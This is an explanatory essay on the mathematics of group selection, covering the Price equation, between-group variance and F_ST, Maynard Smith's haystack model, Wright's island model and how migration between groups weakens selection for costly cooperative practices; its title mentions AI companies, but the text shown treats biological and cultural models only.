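# How migration between groups weakens group selection, and whether the same happens among AI companies

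## How differences between groups let selection favour a costly practice

Group selection is the process in which a trait becomes more or less common because some groups grow, survive or send out members more than others do. Biologists proposed it to explain traits that harm the individuals that have them but help others in their group. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call draws the predator's attention to itself while its neighbours escape, so silent monkeys should leave more young than callers in the same troop. But a troop with many callers may outlast a troop with few. Migration between troops weakens this effect because it tends to make them alike, and calling can't help one troop outlast another if callers are equally common in both. The same reasoning applies to habits and working methods that people copy from one another, and so to organisations whose members come and go, including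 AI companies.

Biologists call a trait like alarm-calling "altruism", without implying that the animal means well. The broader term "costly practice" covers any trait or habit, genetic or not, that puts its carriers at a disadvantage within their group but makes the group more successful. *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2002) gives two conditions for it: carriers do worse than non-carriers in any mixed group, and the group's total output rises with the number of carriers.

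The disadvantage of a costly practice is relative to group-mates. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith imagine a tandem bicycle race with a prize of 20 dollars, which the two riders split. Each rider can spend a dollar on special shoes, and each pair adds 50 percentage points to the team's chance of winning. If only one rider buys shoes, the buyer can expect to net 4 dollars and the partner 5. The buyer does worse than the partner but better than if neither had bought shoes, when both could expect nothing.

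### The dispute after Wynne-Edwards

In the mid-twentieth century many biologists assumed that selection produces whatever is good for the species. The Scottish biologist Vero Wynne-Edwards turned this assumption into an explicit theory in a 1962 book. He argued that animals limit their own numbers, using displays that reveal how crowded the population is, because a population that breeds as fast as it can ends in starvation. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection*, he knew that less prudent animals might undercut this restraint from inside the group, but he thought that selection between groups would easily win. John Maynard Smith disputed this in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964). In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *The first idea of population regulation by group selection*, he recalled that his mathematical model allowed selection between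 groups to work only if the members of each group were genetically very similar and the groups differed from one another. George Williams's book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) added to the criticism. The main objection is called "subversion from within", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains it. A single selfish mutant in a group of altruists enjoys the benefits, makes none of the sacrifices and out-reproduces everyone else. Since individuals reproduce much faster than groups do, the selfish type will usually take over before differences between groups can have much effect.

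Group selection then fell into disrepute for about a decade. Several researchers independently reopened the question in 1975 and 1976, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, and few theorists now deny that the process can happen. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, attributes part of the old dispute to confusion between the fairly weak claim that selection acts between groups and the much stronger claim that groups are units built for their own success. The stronger claim requires selection within groups to vanish almost completely. The remaining questions are mostly about how different groups have to be and how much the practice can disadvantage those who follow it.

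### Measuring how much groups differ

Maynard Smith's requirement that members of a group be alike and that groups differ from each other can be stated exactly. Suppose everyone either follows a practice or does not, where p is the share of followers in the whole population and p_i is the share in group i.

Between-group variance, V_B, is the average squared distance of the groups from the overall share, with larger groups counting for more:

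V_B = average of (p_i − p)² = (average of p_i²) − p²

Within-group variance, V_W, measures how mixed the groups are inside:

V_W = average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The product p_i(1 − p_i) reaches its maximum of 0.25 in a group that splits down the middle. It is zero in a group where everyone does the same thing. Adding the two formulas cancels the average of p_i² and leaves

V_B + V_W = p(1 − p)

So for a given overall share there is a fixed amount of variance to go round, and whatever mixing takes out of V_B it puts into V_W. The statistic F_ST is the fraction that lies between groups:

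F_ST = V_B / [p(1 − p)]

F_ST is 0 when the same share of people follow the practice in every group, and 1 when everyone within each group does the same thing but the groups differ. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced it for genes, but the formula also works for cultural practices. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework*, a study of Californian wine growing, reports F_ST for 44 vineyard management practices across three regional groups.

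### One step of selection

George Price published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in an average into two parts. Rogers (1990), in *Group Selection by Selective Emigration*, applied it to groups that exchange members.

Let w_i be the success of group i relative to the average, so that a group with w_i = 1.03 contributes 3% more than its share to the next generation. Let p_i′ be the share of carriers among the members whom group i contributes. The new overall share is then the average of w_i p_i′. Subtract the old share p, and add and subtract the average of w_i p_i:

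Δp = [(average of w_i p_i) − p] + [average of w_i(p_i′ − p_i)]

The left-hand bracket is the change that would occur if some groups outgrew others but every group kept its composition. The right-hand bracket contains the changes within groups. The steps so far only rearrange terms and require no assumptions about mechanism.

Rogers then assumes that a group's success rises linearly with its share of carriers: w_i = 1 + b(p_i − p). Here b is the difference in success between a group consisting only of carriers and a group with none. With this substitution, the left-hand bracket becomes b × (average of p_i² − p²), which is b V_B.

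Inside groups, let carriers leave 1 − c offspring (or imitators) for each one that a non-carrier leaves. The share in group i moves from p_i to p_i(1 − c)/(1 − c p_i), which is a fall of very nearly c p_i(1 − p_i) when c is small. Averaging over groups gives c V_W, provided that selection is weak at both levels. Hence

Δp = b V_B − c V_W

The cost bites only where carriers and non-carriers live side by side, since in a uniform group there is nobody to lose ground to. The benefit, for its part, counts only to the extent that groups differ. Replacing V_B by F_ST p(1 − p) and V_W by (1 − F_ST) p(1 − p) turns the equation into

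Δp = p(1 − p)[b F_ST − c(1 − F_ST)]

and the practice spreads only if

c/b < F_ST / (1 − F_ST)

This condition is hard to meet when groups are similar. The gain b must exceed the cost c when F_ST is 0.5, 9 times the cost when it is 0.1, and 99 times the cost when it is 0.01. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* recommends the same inequality for learned practices, on the grounds that its assumptions carry over from genes to culture.

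(A trap for anyone comparing papers: the letter b does not always stand for the same thing. Rogers's b is the net effect on the group, after the carriers have paid. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, use b for the gross benefit, before the cost comes off. In their units the condition reads c/b < F_ST, which looks different and is the same rule.)

### Two groups, before and after mixing

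Take two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of the members cooperate, and in the other 20%, so the overall share is 50%. Let b be 0.10 and c be 0.04. Each group lies 0.3 away from the overall share, which makes V_B equal to 0.3², or 0.09. V_W is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The change in one step is

Δp = 0.10 × 0.09 − 0.04 × 0.16 = 0.0090 − 0.0064 = 0.0026

Within each group, the cooperators lose 0.64 percentage points, so their shares drop from 80% to 79.36% and from 20% to 19.36%. But the more cooperative group does 3% better than average, and the other group does 3% worse. Weighting the new shares by 1.03 and 0.97 gives an overall share of 50.26%, up from 50%. Cooperation therefore becomes more common in the population even though it becomes less common in each group, a pattern statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

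In the next case, the groups mix before selection acts. A random 20% of each group leaves for a common pool, which is half cooperators, and each group fills its empty places with a random draw from that pool. The share of cooperators is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%, or 74%, in the cooperative group and 26% in the other.

| | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators in the two groups | 80% and 20% | 74% and 26% |
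| V_B | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
| V_W | 0.16 | 0.1924 |
| F_ST | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| F_ST / (1 − F_ST), against c/b = 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Gain from differences between groups (b V_B) | 0.0090 | 0.0058 |
| Loss inside groups (c V_W) | 0.0064 | 0.0077 |
| Change in one step | +0.0026 | −0.0019 |

The practice disadvantages cooperators and helps groups as much as it did before, and cooperators still make up 50% of the overall population. Only the mixing has changed, and cooperation now declines.

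Replacing 20% of every group from the common pool shrinks each group's distance from the average by 20%. The variance between groups, V_B, depends on the square of that distance, so it falls by 36%. In general, replacing a fraction m of every group multiplies V_B by (1 − m)². In this example, selection turns against the costly practice when m reaches about 11%.

Arithmetic of this kind lies behind the usual view that group selection matters most where few individuals move between groups. Rogers cites a dozen works in support of that view, starting with one by Wright in 1932. (He himself rejects it for groups that succeed by exporting migrants, because b then rises with the migration rate. The example holds b fixed.)

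We can also do this calculation without referring to the success of groups. Before the mixing, the average cooperator belongs to a group with 68% cooperators and the average non-cooperator to a group with 32%. The gap, 0.36, is exactly F_ST. Living among cooperators gives a gross benefit of 0.14 per unit of their frequency (the net 0.10 plus the 0.04 that each cooperator loses by cooperating). Cooperators therefore gain 0.14 × 0.36, or about 0.050, more from their groups than non-cooperators do, which exceeds the 0.04 they lose. After the mixing, the gap is only 0.23 and the extra gain about 0.032, which no longer makes up for the loss. Migration hurts the practice because more of its benefits go to people who do not cooperate.

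Kerr and Godfrey-Smith prove that, in models of this kind, any account that assigns success to groups can be translated into one that assigns it only to individuals in their social surroundings, and vice versa. For the same reason, many theorists regard group selection and kin selection (selection for helping relatives, who tend to share the helper's genes) as two descriptions of one process. Living among relatives is one way for helpers to have more helpers around them than non-helpers do, but any other cause of that difference would have the same effect.

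### What the equation leaves open

Variance between groups is necessary for group selection, but it is not enough. Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, also requires that groups differ in success and that their success is correlated with the frequency of the trait. If each group sends a fixed quota of members into the next generation, however well it has done, then b is zero and group selection does not occur, even with F_ST close to 1. The same holds if groups flourish or fail for reasons unrelated to the trait, such as where hurricanes strike.

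The linear relationship between frequency and success is also an assumption, and Beheim and Bell doubt that it fits most of social life. The payoff of a behaviour often depends on how common it already is. Jumping a queue, for example, provokes anger where it is rare but not where everybody does it. Beheim and Bell show that for some payoffs of this sort, a higher F_ST makes it harder for a practice that benefits the group to spread.

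A more basic limit is that Price's equation is an identity, true of any two populations, and some critics call it empty for that reason. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, reports that they compare it to a footballer's plan to win "by scoring more goals than the other team", but defends it as a definition of selection that was never meant to forecast anything. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) likewise treats the version with groups inside a population as a tautology in expanded notation. All the empirical content of b V_B − c V_W therefore comes from the values entered for its terms, which have to come from measurement or from a model of how groups live.

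V_B is the hardest of these quantities to supply because it changes over time. The equation covers a single step, using the make-up of today's groups to calculate tomorrow's overall share of cooperators. The next step requires the make-up of tomorrow's groups, which the overall share does not determine. A population with 50% cooperators may consist of two groups at 80% and 20%, or two groups at 50% each. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith say that a model lacks "dynamic sufficiency" until it includes a rule for how groups form. If the groups at 80% and 20% exchange a fifth of their members at every step, the gap between them keeps shrinking unless something widens it again. How far it shrinks depends on whether groups last and exchange members steadily, or break up from time to time and re-form from a common pool.

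## Groups that dissolve and re-form: the haystack model

Maynard Smith's 1964 model, which he set against Wynne-Edwards, uses a simple rule for forming groups. All the groups break up at the same time, their members mix completely, and new groups start from the mixture. He illustrated the rule with mice that live only in haystacks. Each summer a few mice colonise each haystack in a meadow, and their descendants breed inside it without meeting any others. At harvest the stacks disappear and the mice scatter. The next year, a few survivors drawn at random from the whole meadow settle each new stack. Migration is therefore absent for most of the year and complete after harvest.

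Some organisms live roughly like this. *The Efficacy of Group Selection is Increased by Coexistence Dynamics within Groups* (Powers, Penn and Watson, 2012) mentions soil microbes that rainstorms occasionally mix, and a desert leaf-cutting ant whose colonies periodically disband.

Maynard Smith built the haystack model to meet three conditions that he thought group selection needed, which *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* (2012) quotes from his paper. Groups must breed in isolation for a while, because restrained animals disappear from mixed groups. Each group must be started by one or a few founders, because otherwise no group would consist only of restrained animals. And a group that has used up its own food must not immediately take its neighbours' food.

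### Two mice to a haystack

In the original version, a single fertilised female founds each stack. She brings four copies of the relevant gene, two of her own and two from her mate (Prosocial World). Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, replaces her with two asexual founders. The mathematics stays the same because by harvest every stack contains only one version of the gene, so each parent carries two identical copies and counts as a single draw.

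Mice are either timid or aggressive. Two timid founders leave only timid descendants, and two aggressive founders only aggressive ones. In a mixed stack the aggressive founder's descendants eliminate the timid founder's completely, and by harvest they are as numerous as the mice in an all-aggressive stack. Call that number r. An all-timid stack produces more, namely r(1 + K), so K measures how much timidity helps the group. The number of descendants that one founder leaves depends on its partner:

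| | Timid partner | Aggressive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Timid founder | r(1 + K)/2 | 0 |
| Aggressive founder | r | r/2 |

Let x be the share of timid mice in the meadow. Since founders pair up at random, any founder has a timid partner with probability x. The expected numbers of descendants are

timid founder: x r(1 + K)/2

aggressive founder: x r + (1 − x) r/2 = r(1 + x)/2

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

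(r/2)(xK − 1)

So timid mice become more common only if xK is greater than 1. This requires K to be greater than 1, which means an all-timid stack must produce more than twice as many mice as any other. The timid share must also already exceed 1/K. A single timid mutant in an aggressive meadow always gets an aggressive partner and leaves no descendants, however productive an all-timid stack would have been.

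With K = 2, the threshold is 50%. Here is one summer in a meadow of 100 stacks, starting a little above the threshold and a little below it:

| | 60% timid | 40% timid |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks with two timid founders | 36 | 16 |
| Mixed stacks | 48 | 48 |
| Stacks with two aggressive founders | 16 | 36 |
| Timid mice at harvest | 108r | 48r |
| Aggressive mice at harvest | 64r | 84r |
| Timid share next year | 62.8% | 36.4% |

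In general, if the timid share is x one year, it is x²(1 + K)/(1 + Kx²) the next. At this rate, the timid share rises above 90% in the first meadow in eight summers and falls below 2% in the second in six.

Something similar may happen in *Caenorhabditis* nematodes, which colonise short-lived patches of habitat, multiply until they exhaust them, and then produce a special form that disperses. Some of their genes kill offspring that fail to inherit them. *Selfing is the safest sex for Caenorhabditis tropicalis* predicts that patches in which every founder carries two copies of the same version of such a gene will lose no young this way and grow largest. Since the rarer version mostly occurs in mixed patches, living in patches should make the more common version even more common.

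### The number of founders

Maynard Smith's insistence on few founders has a simple statistical basis. The make-up of a new group is an average over N random draws from the meadow. A single draw has variance x(1 − x), and the average of N independent draws has variance x(1 − x)/N. That is the between-group variance at founding, so

F_ST = 1/N

Groups started by two asexual founders have an F_ST of 1/2, those started by ten have 1/10, and those started by fifty have 1/50. For a single round of selection with N founders per group, the cost-benefit condition requires the net gain to the group, b, to exceed N − 1 times the cost, c. With fifty founders, b must be more than 49 times c.

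The condition holds only when a founder does better by cooperating than by not cooperating, though it still does worse than its group-mates. The gross benefit of the practice is b + c, and each founder that follows it gets back one Nth of the benefit it creates. The condition b > (N − 1)c is equivalent to (b + c)/N > c, which means that the founder's own share of the benefit exceeds its cost. Bergstrom reports that the biologist David Sloan Wilson called such cooperation "weak altruism", while Alan Grafen preferred "a self-interested refusal to be spiteful".

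Bergstrom proves a more general version of the result. If founders form groups at random, and the number of descendants each one leaves follows a prisoner's dilemma, then the only stable outcome is a population of defectors. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, although all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

In this game, a defecting founder leaves more descendants than a cooperating founder with the same companions. Random grouping makes each set of companions equally likely for both types. Averaged over all possible sets, defectors therefore leave more descendants than cooperators in every period, until the cooperators are gone.

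This is consistent with an F_ST of 1/10. Differences between groups do give cooperators more cooperative groups on average, but only because each cooperator is counted in its own group. When ten founders are drawn at random, a cooperator's group contains on average one more cooperator than a defector's group does, but the extra one is the cooperator itself, and its nine companions are no more likely to be cooperators than a defector's are.

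Cooperation can thus survive in two ways: founders don't meet at random, or the game between them isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The timid mice depend on the second. If K is greater than 1, a founder leaves more descendants by matching its partner, so with a timid partner it does better to be timid too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. If K is less than 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and timid mice die out from any starting frequency below 100%.

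### Time in isolation

In the haystack story, defectors have always taken over a mixed stack completely by harvest. Cohen and Eshel (1976), in *On the founder effect and the evolution of altruistic traits*, instead give the takeover a definite speed and allow any number of founders. In their model, which Bergstrom summarises, if a share x of a group cooperates, its defectors multiply at the rate a + bx and its cooperators at a + bx − c, where b is the gross benefit. If groups break up soon after they form, cooperators take over when b/N exceeds c and defectors take over otherwise, much as in the single round above. But if groups last long enough and b exceeds c, a population of cooperators and a population of defectors are both stable.

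Some numbers show why. Take ten founders per group, with b = 0.3 and c = 0.1 per week, and leave out a, which multiplies everyone's numbers equally. Suppose one defector appears in a population of cooperators. Solving the equations gives the descendants that each kind of founder leaves:

| Weeks until groups break up | Defector with nine cooperators | Cooperator in an all-cooperator group |
|---|---|---|
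| 10 | 12 | 7 |
| 20 | 92 | 55 |
| 30 | 329 | 403 |

The defector's family grows fastest while it has cooperators to exploit. As it fills the group, few cooperators remain and its growth stalls, while the all-cooperator groups keep growing at the same rate. If the groups break up after about week 28, the founding defector would have left more descendants by cooperating. So group members alive at the same time always face a prisoner's dilemma, but founders, scored by their descendants at break-up, do not if the groups last that long.

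This protects cooperation once it is common but doesn't help it get started. After 30 weeks, a lone cooperator among nine defectors leaves 0.07 times as many descendants as a defector in an all-defector group. With two founders instead of ten, a rare cooperator leaves 1.15 times as many descendants as the typical defector after 10 weeks, but only 0.74 times as many after 20. Rare cooperators can therefore spread if groups start small enough and break up early enough, in this case before about week 14.

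The main complaint against Maynard Smith's version is that it excludes that possibility. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022), Wilson's own account of the dispute, objects that the docile gene in the haystacks "is as disadvantageous as it can possibly be". Altruism doesn't require one aggressive gene to eliminate three docile ones before harvest. In Wilson's example, a group starts with one altruistic gene and three selfish ones. Ten generations later, the altruistic gene might have fallen from 25% to 8%, and the group might be 40% more productive than a wholly selfish one. Both figures would depend on the costs and benefits of altruism. Wilson simulated such haystacks in a 1987 paper and found that altruism could evolve at reasonable costs and benefits, even when it started out rare.

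*Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* argues the opposite, that Maynard Smith tried to favour group selection. Both readings have some support. The assumptions of complete isolation and two founders favour the timid mice, but the assumption that they are totally eliminated from every mixed stack is nearly as harsh as possible, and it produces the 1/K threshold.

Taylor and Wilson (1988), in *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks*, followed the simulations with a calculation. A single mated female founds each group, the group breeds at random for G generations, and then everyone disperses. Altruism spreads if

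bR > c

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the total benefit to its group-mates and R is their relatedness, a measure of how much likelier than average they are to carry the altruist's genes. If the group disperses after one generation, its members are full siblings and R is 1/2, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Longer isolation raises R through genetic drift. The founding pair bring four copies of each gene into the group, and every generation is a random sample of the one before, so by chance some copies disappear and others multiply. Eventually only one is left. Drift works faster in small groups:

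| Generations in isolation | R with group size 20 | R with group size 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

When R is 0.96, the benefit has to exceed the cost by only about 4%. But these groups stay the same size for all 80 generations. When groups triple every generation, R levels off at about 0.56 however long they last, because there is little genetic drift in a large group.

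(Their letter m is another trap. It stands for the probability that a female mates inside her group before she leaves, so a high m means less mixing, and an m of 1 makes every member of a group genetically identical. In most other work on group selection, m is the migration rate and a high m means more mixing.)

Taylor and Wilson caution that they calculated R for a gene that selection does not affect. The table's values for long isolation therefore hold only if altruism's effects on fitness are so small that drift alters the groups far more than selection does. Even a slight disadvantage to altruists builds up if it recurs every generation. At 4% per generation, the ratio of altruists to non-altruists in a mixed group falls to about a twenty-fifth of its starting value after 80 generations. Taylor and Wilson avoid this problem by considering only altruism in the last generation before dispersal.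 They also point out that help given earlier may achieve nothing if every group fills up to the same maximum size, since it then changes who disperses but not how many.

Longer isolation thus helps altruists by letting the more cooperative groups outgrow the others and by making group-mates more alike, but it also gives selfish types time to take over. Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated this trade-off in populations that began with equal numbers of altruists and selfish types, divided into groups of two to ten. In the favourable cases, the overall share of altruists fell at first, rose above its starting level as the better groups grew, and then sank towards zero. Altruism could survive only if the groups broke up during the middle phase, which lasted longer when groups were smaller or the ratio of benefit to cost was higher. In the less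 favourable cases there was no such phase, and regrouping at random after every generation always drove the altruists out.

Cooper and Wallace also let individuals occasionally change type at random. Without these mutations, any group that started with only altruists would stay that way and eventually dominate the population, which they regarded as an artefact. Altruism still survived in some runs with mutation, so the result does not depend on uniform groups.

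### Cooperators that persist inside groups

In all of these models, selfish types would eventually eliminate cooperators from any mixed group that stayed together. Powers and colleagues compared this case with one in which both types persist. They used standard equations from ecology, in which crowding by either type slows the growth of both. If selfish individuals crowd cooperators slightly more than they crowd one another, the cooperators die out within the group. When Powers and colleagues swapped the strengths of these two effects, which differed by only about 5%, the group settled at roughly 17% cooperators.

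They varied the number of founders per group from 1 to 100 and ran each population through 5,000 rounds of mixing and regrouping. Where selfish types would have excluded cooperators without grouping, cooperation took over the whole population if founding groups were small, but grouping had no effect above ten founders. Where the two types would have coexisted without grouping, it raised the share of cooperators above 17% at every size tested.

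Random founding gives an F_ST of 1/N in both cases, but the between-group variance is x(1 − x)/N, where x is the share of cooperators in the common pool. This variance vanishes if x falls to zero. Coexistence keeps x above zero, so the groups in each new set differ at least a little. The effect may be small in large groups, and Powers and colleagues make no claim about its size. It was weaker when they chose values that left only 2% cooperators in a settled group. Their cooperators are also weak altruists, which means they gain in absolute terms from cooperating.

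### Colonists from one group or from many

The common pool is also an assumption, arguably the most important one. Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species*, compared two ways of founding a new population. In the "migrant pool" model, the colonists are a random sample of the whole species, as in the haystack model. In the "propagule pool" model, they all come from one existing population.

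If N asexual founders start each group, his formulas give an F_ST among the new groups of

common pool: 1/N

single source: 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × (F_ST among the old groups)

Drawing colonists from a common pool removes the existing differences between groups, so the new groups differ only by chance in who founds them. If each new group's colonists come from a single old group, the existing differences persist and chance adds to them. Suppose two groups have 80% and 20% cooperators, which gives an F_ST of 0.36, and ten founders start each new group. F_ST falls to 0.10 if the founders come from a common pool and rises to 0.42 if they come from a single source. A costly practice whose cost is 0.4 of the net gain to the group needs an F_ST of about 0.29 to spread, so it would decline after common-pool colonisation and spread after single-source colonisation.

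The mice make the contrast starker still. Every stack is uniform by harvest, and the scattering is what creates mixed stacks the next year. Suppose instead that both founders of a new stack always came from the same old one, and that more productive stacks founded proportionately more new ones. Mixed stacks would never form, and timid mice would spread from any frequency for any K above zero. With K = 2 and 1% timid mice, one summer of this takes the timid share to 2.9%, whereas a common pool takes it to 0.03%. (An aggressive mutant or stray would still ruin any timid stack it got into, along with all the stacks descended from it.)

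Slatkin left selection out of these calculations and studied it with Michael Wade in a paper the following year. He found that the extinction and refounding of populations can make them either more different or more alike. Refounding a population from a few colonists adds chance differences, but it also moves genes between populations. In one of his models, populations of 100 replace 5% of their members with migrants each generation. If more than about ten colonists from a common pool refound each extinct population, the populations end up more alike than if none ever died out. In another model, where all migrants come from the other populations, refounding always makes populations more alike, and enough of it can stop them from diverging even with no other migration.

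Few real populations have groups that all dissolve at once, as the haystacks do. Bergstrom cites several models in which groups die out at different times and migrants move between the groups that remain. Groups with many defectors die out more often. Cooperators can persist in these models too, more easily when few individuals found each group, when selfish groups die out much more often than cooperative ones, and when migration is low.

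## Groups that exchange members steadily: the island model

Groups that last usually gain and lose a few members all the time. Sewall Wright's island model of 1931 is the standard description of this case. It has an unlimited number of groups of N individuals. In every generation, each group sends a fraction m of its members into a common pool and takes the same number back at random. *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration* (Whitlock and McCauley, 1999) explains that in this model, distance doesn't affect where migrants go, groups never die out, and neither selection nor mutation affects the gene in question.

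### Migration against chance

Newcomers are a random sample of the whole population, so one round of migration on average moves the share in group i from p_i to

(1 − m)p_i + m p

As in the earlier example of two groups, each round of migration multiplies V_B by (1 − m)², so after t rounds the factor is (1 − m)^(2t). If the groups in that example, which start with 80% and 20% cooperators, keep replacing a fifth of their members each round, they will have about 60% and 40% cooperators after five rounds and 53% and 47% after ten. By then, only 1% of the original V_B remains. Lower migration only slows this decline. At 1% per generation, V_B halves every 34 generations.

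In Wright's model, differences between groups persist because genetic drift keeps renewing them. A group of N diploid individuals has 2N copies of each gene, two per individual. Drawing the next generation from these copies has the same effect as drawing 2N founders, so the share scatters around p_i with variance p_i(1 − p_i)/2N. On average across groups, drift converts 1/2N of the within-group variance into between-group variance each generation.

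Migration meanwhile removes a fraction of V_B that is close to 2m when m is small. The two processes balance when

2m V_B = V_W/2N

so that V_B/V_W = 1/(4Nm), and

F_ST = 1/(1 + 4Nm)

The exact value just after reproduction is 1/[2N − (2N − 1)(1 − m)²], which gives 0.203 instead of 0.200 for 50 individuals and 2% migration. Haploid organisms have one copy of each gene, so drift is twice as strong and F_ST is 1/(1 + 2Nm).

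A costly practice spreads if c/b is less than F_ST/(1 − F_ST), which is the same as V_B/V_W. In the island model the condition therefore becomes

b/c > 4Nm

| Migrants per group per generation (Nm) | F_ST | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 40 |

Suppose carriers leave 1% fewer offspring than their group-mates. With one migrant per generation, a group of carriers has to outgrow a group without any by more than 4% per generation. With ten migrants per generation, the difference has to exceed 40%.

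The threshold depends on the number of migrants, not the fraction of the group they make up. One migrant changes a group of 5,000 far less than a group of 50, but drift is also a hundred times weaker in the larger group, so the migrant has correspondingly less variation to undo. With one migrant per generation, F_ST settles at about 0.2 in both cases. According to Whitlock and McCauley, this approximation holds up to a migration rate of roughly 10%.

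Group size does affect how long the balance takes to establish itself. The time for F_ST to get halfway from an old value to a new one is, in generations,

ln(1/2) / ln[(1 − m)²(1 − 1/2N)]

With one migrant per generation, this comes to 14 generations for groups of 50 and almost 1,400 for groups of 5,000.

### Adding competition between groups

In Wright's model, every group keeps N members and sends out the same number of migrants, however cooperative it is, so b is zero. To use his F_ST in the cost-benefit condition, we have to assume that successful groups expand in some way and that selection is too weak to change F_ST.

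The geneticist Motoo Kimura included both kinds of selection in a diffusion model in 1983. A diffusion model describes many small random changes by an equation for a whole distribution. Here the distribution is f(x), the proportion of groups in which the altruistic gene has frequency x. Migration and drift work as in Wright's model. Altruists lose ground inside each group at the rate c x(1 − x), and groups with frequency x become more numerous at the rate b(x − p), which is negative for groups below the average. Kimura found that altruism prevails if b/m is greater than 4Nc, which is the same threshold as before. (His own letters were c for the effect on the group and s′ for the cost.)

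A short calculation confirms the threshold. Without selection, migration and drift produce a distribution proportional to

x^(4Nmp − 1) × (1 − x)^(4Nm(1 − p) − 1)

Selection inside groups pushes them all towards lower frequencies. This changes f(x) at a rate equal to c times the slope of x(1 − x)f(x), which works out as

4Nmc(p − x)f(x)

Competition between groups changes f(x) at the rate

b(x − p)f(x)

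The two rates cancel at every x if b = 4Nmc. At this threshold, the distribution is exactly what migration and drift alone would produce, even if selection is strong compared with either of them.

The conditions are also hard to meet in simulations with more biological detail. Fog (2026), in *Simulation of group selection models*, ran island models, a haystack model and several others over wide ranges of parameters. Group selection overrode individual selection only in narrow parts of those ranges. Fog thinks that insects with sterile workers, some parasites and a few other species meet the conditions, but that humans and most other group-living animals probably never did. In one simulated insect population, altruism kept appearing and vanishing until a second gene, which makes colonies keep outsiders out, became common. Altruism then spread where that gene had stopped immigration.

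### Why the formula misleads in real populations

Because migrants are hard to count but F_ST is easy to estimate from DNA samples, biologists have often used Wright's formula to estimate Nm from F_ST. Whitlock and McCauley counted 13 papers that did so in a single journal in 1997. They argue that these estimates are rarely accurate, because real populations violate nearly all of the model's assumptions.

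The formula assumes that every group receives equally many migrants, and it can underestimate average migration when they don't. If half of the groups receive ten migrants per generation and the other half receive one every ten generations, their F_ST values are 0.024 and 0.71, which average 0.37. The formula converts that average to 0.43 migrants per generation, but the true mean is about 5. The isolated groups dominate the average because F_ST rises steeply at low migration.

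A low F_ST does not prove current migration, because populations that separated recently may still be similar even if no one moves between them now. Local extinction and refounding, by contrast, usually raise F_ST.

Sampling adds further error. Whitlock and McCauley simulated a typical study of five genes from 50 individuals in each of ten groups, where the true Nm was 50. In 1,000 repetitions, 95% of the estimates of Nm fell between 11 and 283.

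The N in the formula is also an "effective" size, which accounts for some individuals leaving many more offspring than others. It averages about a tenth of the head count, though it varies greatly between species. A migrant also counts only if it breeds. A population in which ten animals per group move each generation may therefore have an effective Nm of 1 or less, so the threshold is easier to meet than it seems from counting the animals that move.

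These problems affect estimates of migration from F_ST, but Whitlock and McCauley still consider F_ST itself an excellent measure of how much populations differ. The cost-benefit condition requires only F_ST, so an investigator who knows its value for the costly practice doesn't need Nm. But biologists usually measure F_ST for genetic markers instead, and selection can make the practice's F_ST differ from the markers'. Selection tends to make groups more alike if it favours the same version of a gene everywhere, and less alike if it favours different versions in different places.

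### Cooperation that continues only where it works

Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013), in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, reject the idea that altruism needs very low migration. They quote a review that sets the limit at less than one successful migrant per two populations in a population's lifetime. They attribute such limits to studying only games in which the benefit of cooperation rises linearly with the number of cooperators.

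Their model contains many groups, each with n haploid individuals. Each new group descends from a single old one, and groups with higher average fitness are more likely to be parents. Within the parent group, fitter individuals leave more offspring. Then a randomly chosen fraction m of the whole population swaps groups.

In the simplest game, a cooperator gives up C to create a benefit B, which the other members of the group share. Altruism spreads if F_ST exceeds C/B. If B = 3C, F_ST must be above 1/3, which means less than one migrant per generation. This is the haploid form of the same island threshold, b/c > 2nm, where b is B − C and c is C, so b/c is 2.

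Now let the group play the game T times in a lifetime. Altruists cooperate in the first round, but afterwards only if at least a share C/B of the group cooperated in the previous round, which is the share at which a cooperator breaks even. The preprint of the paper, *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012), includes the condition for large groups and weak selection. The critical F_ST is the solution of

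C/B − F_ST = (T − 1) × F_ST × (1 − C/B)^(1/F_ST)

Solving it for two benefit-cost ratios gives these values:

| Rounds in a lifetime | F_ST needed if B/C = 3 | Migrants per generation | F_ST needed if B/C = 5 | Migrants per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 4.2 | 0.06 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 6.4 | 0.04 | 12 |

With twelve migrants per generation, B would have to be 25 times C in a single-round game, but only five times C in a game of a thousand rounds.

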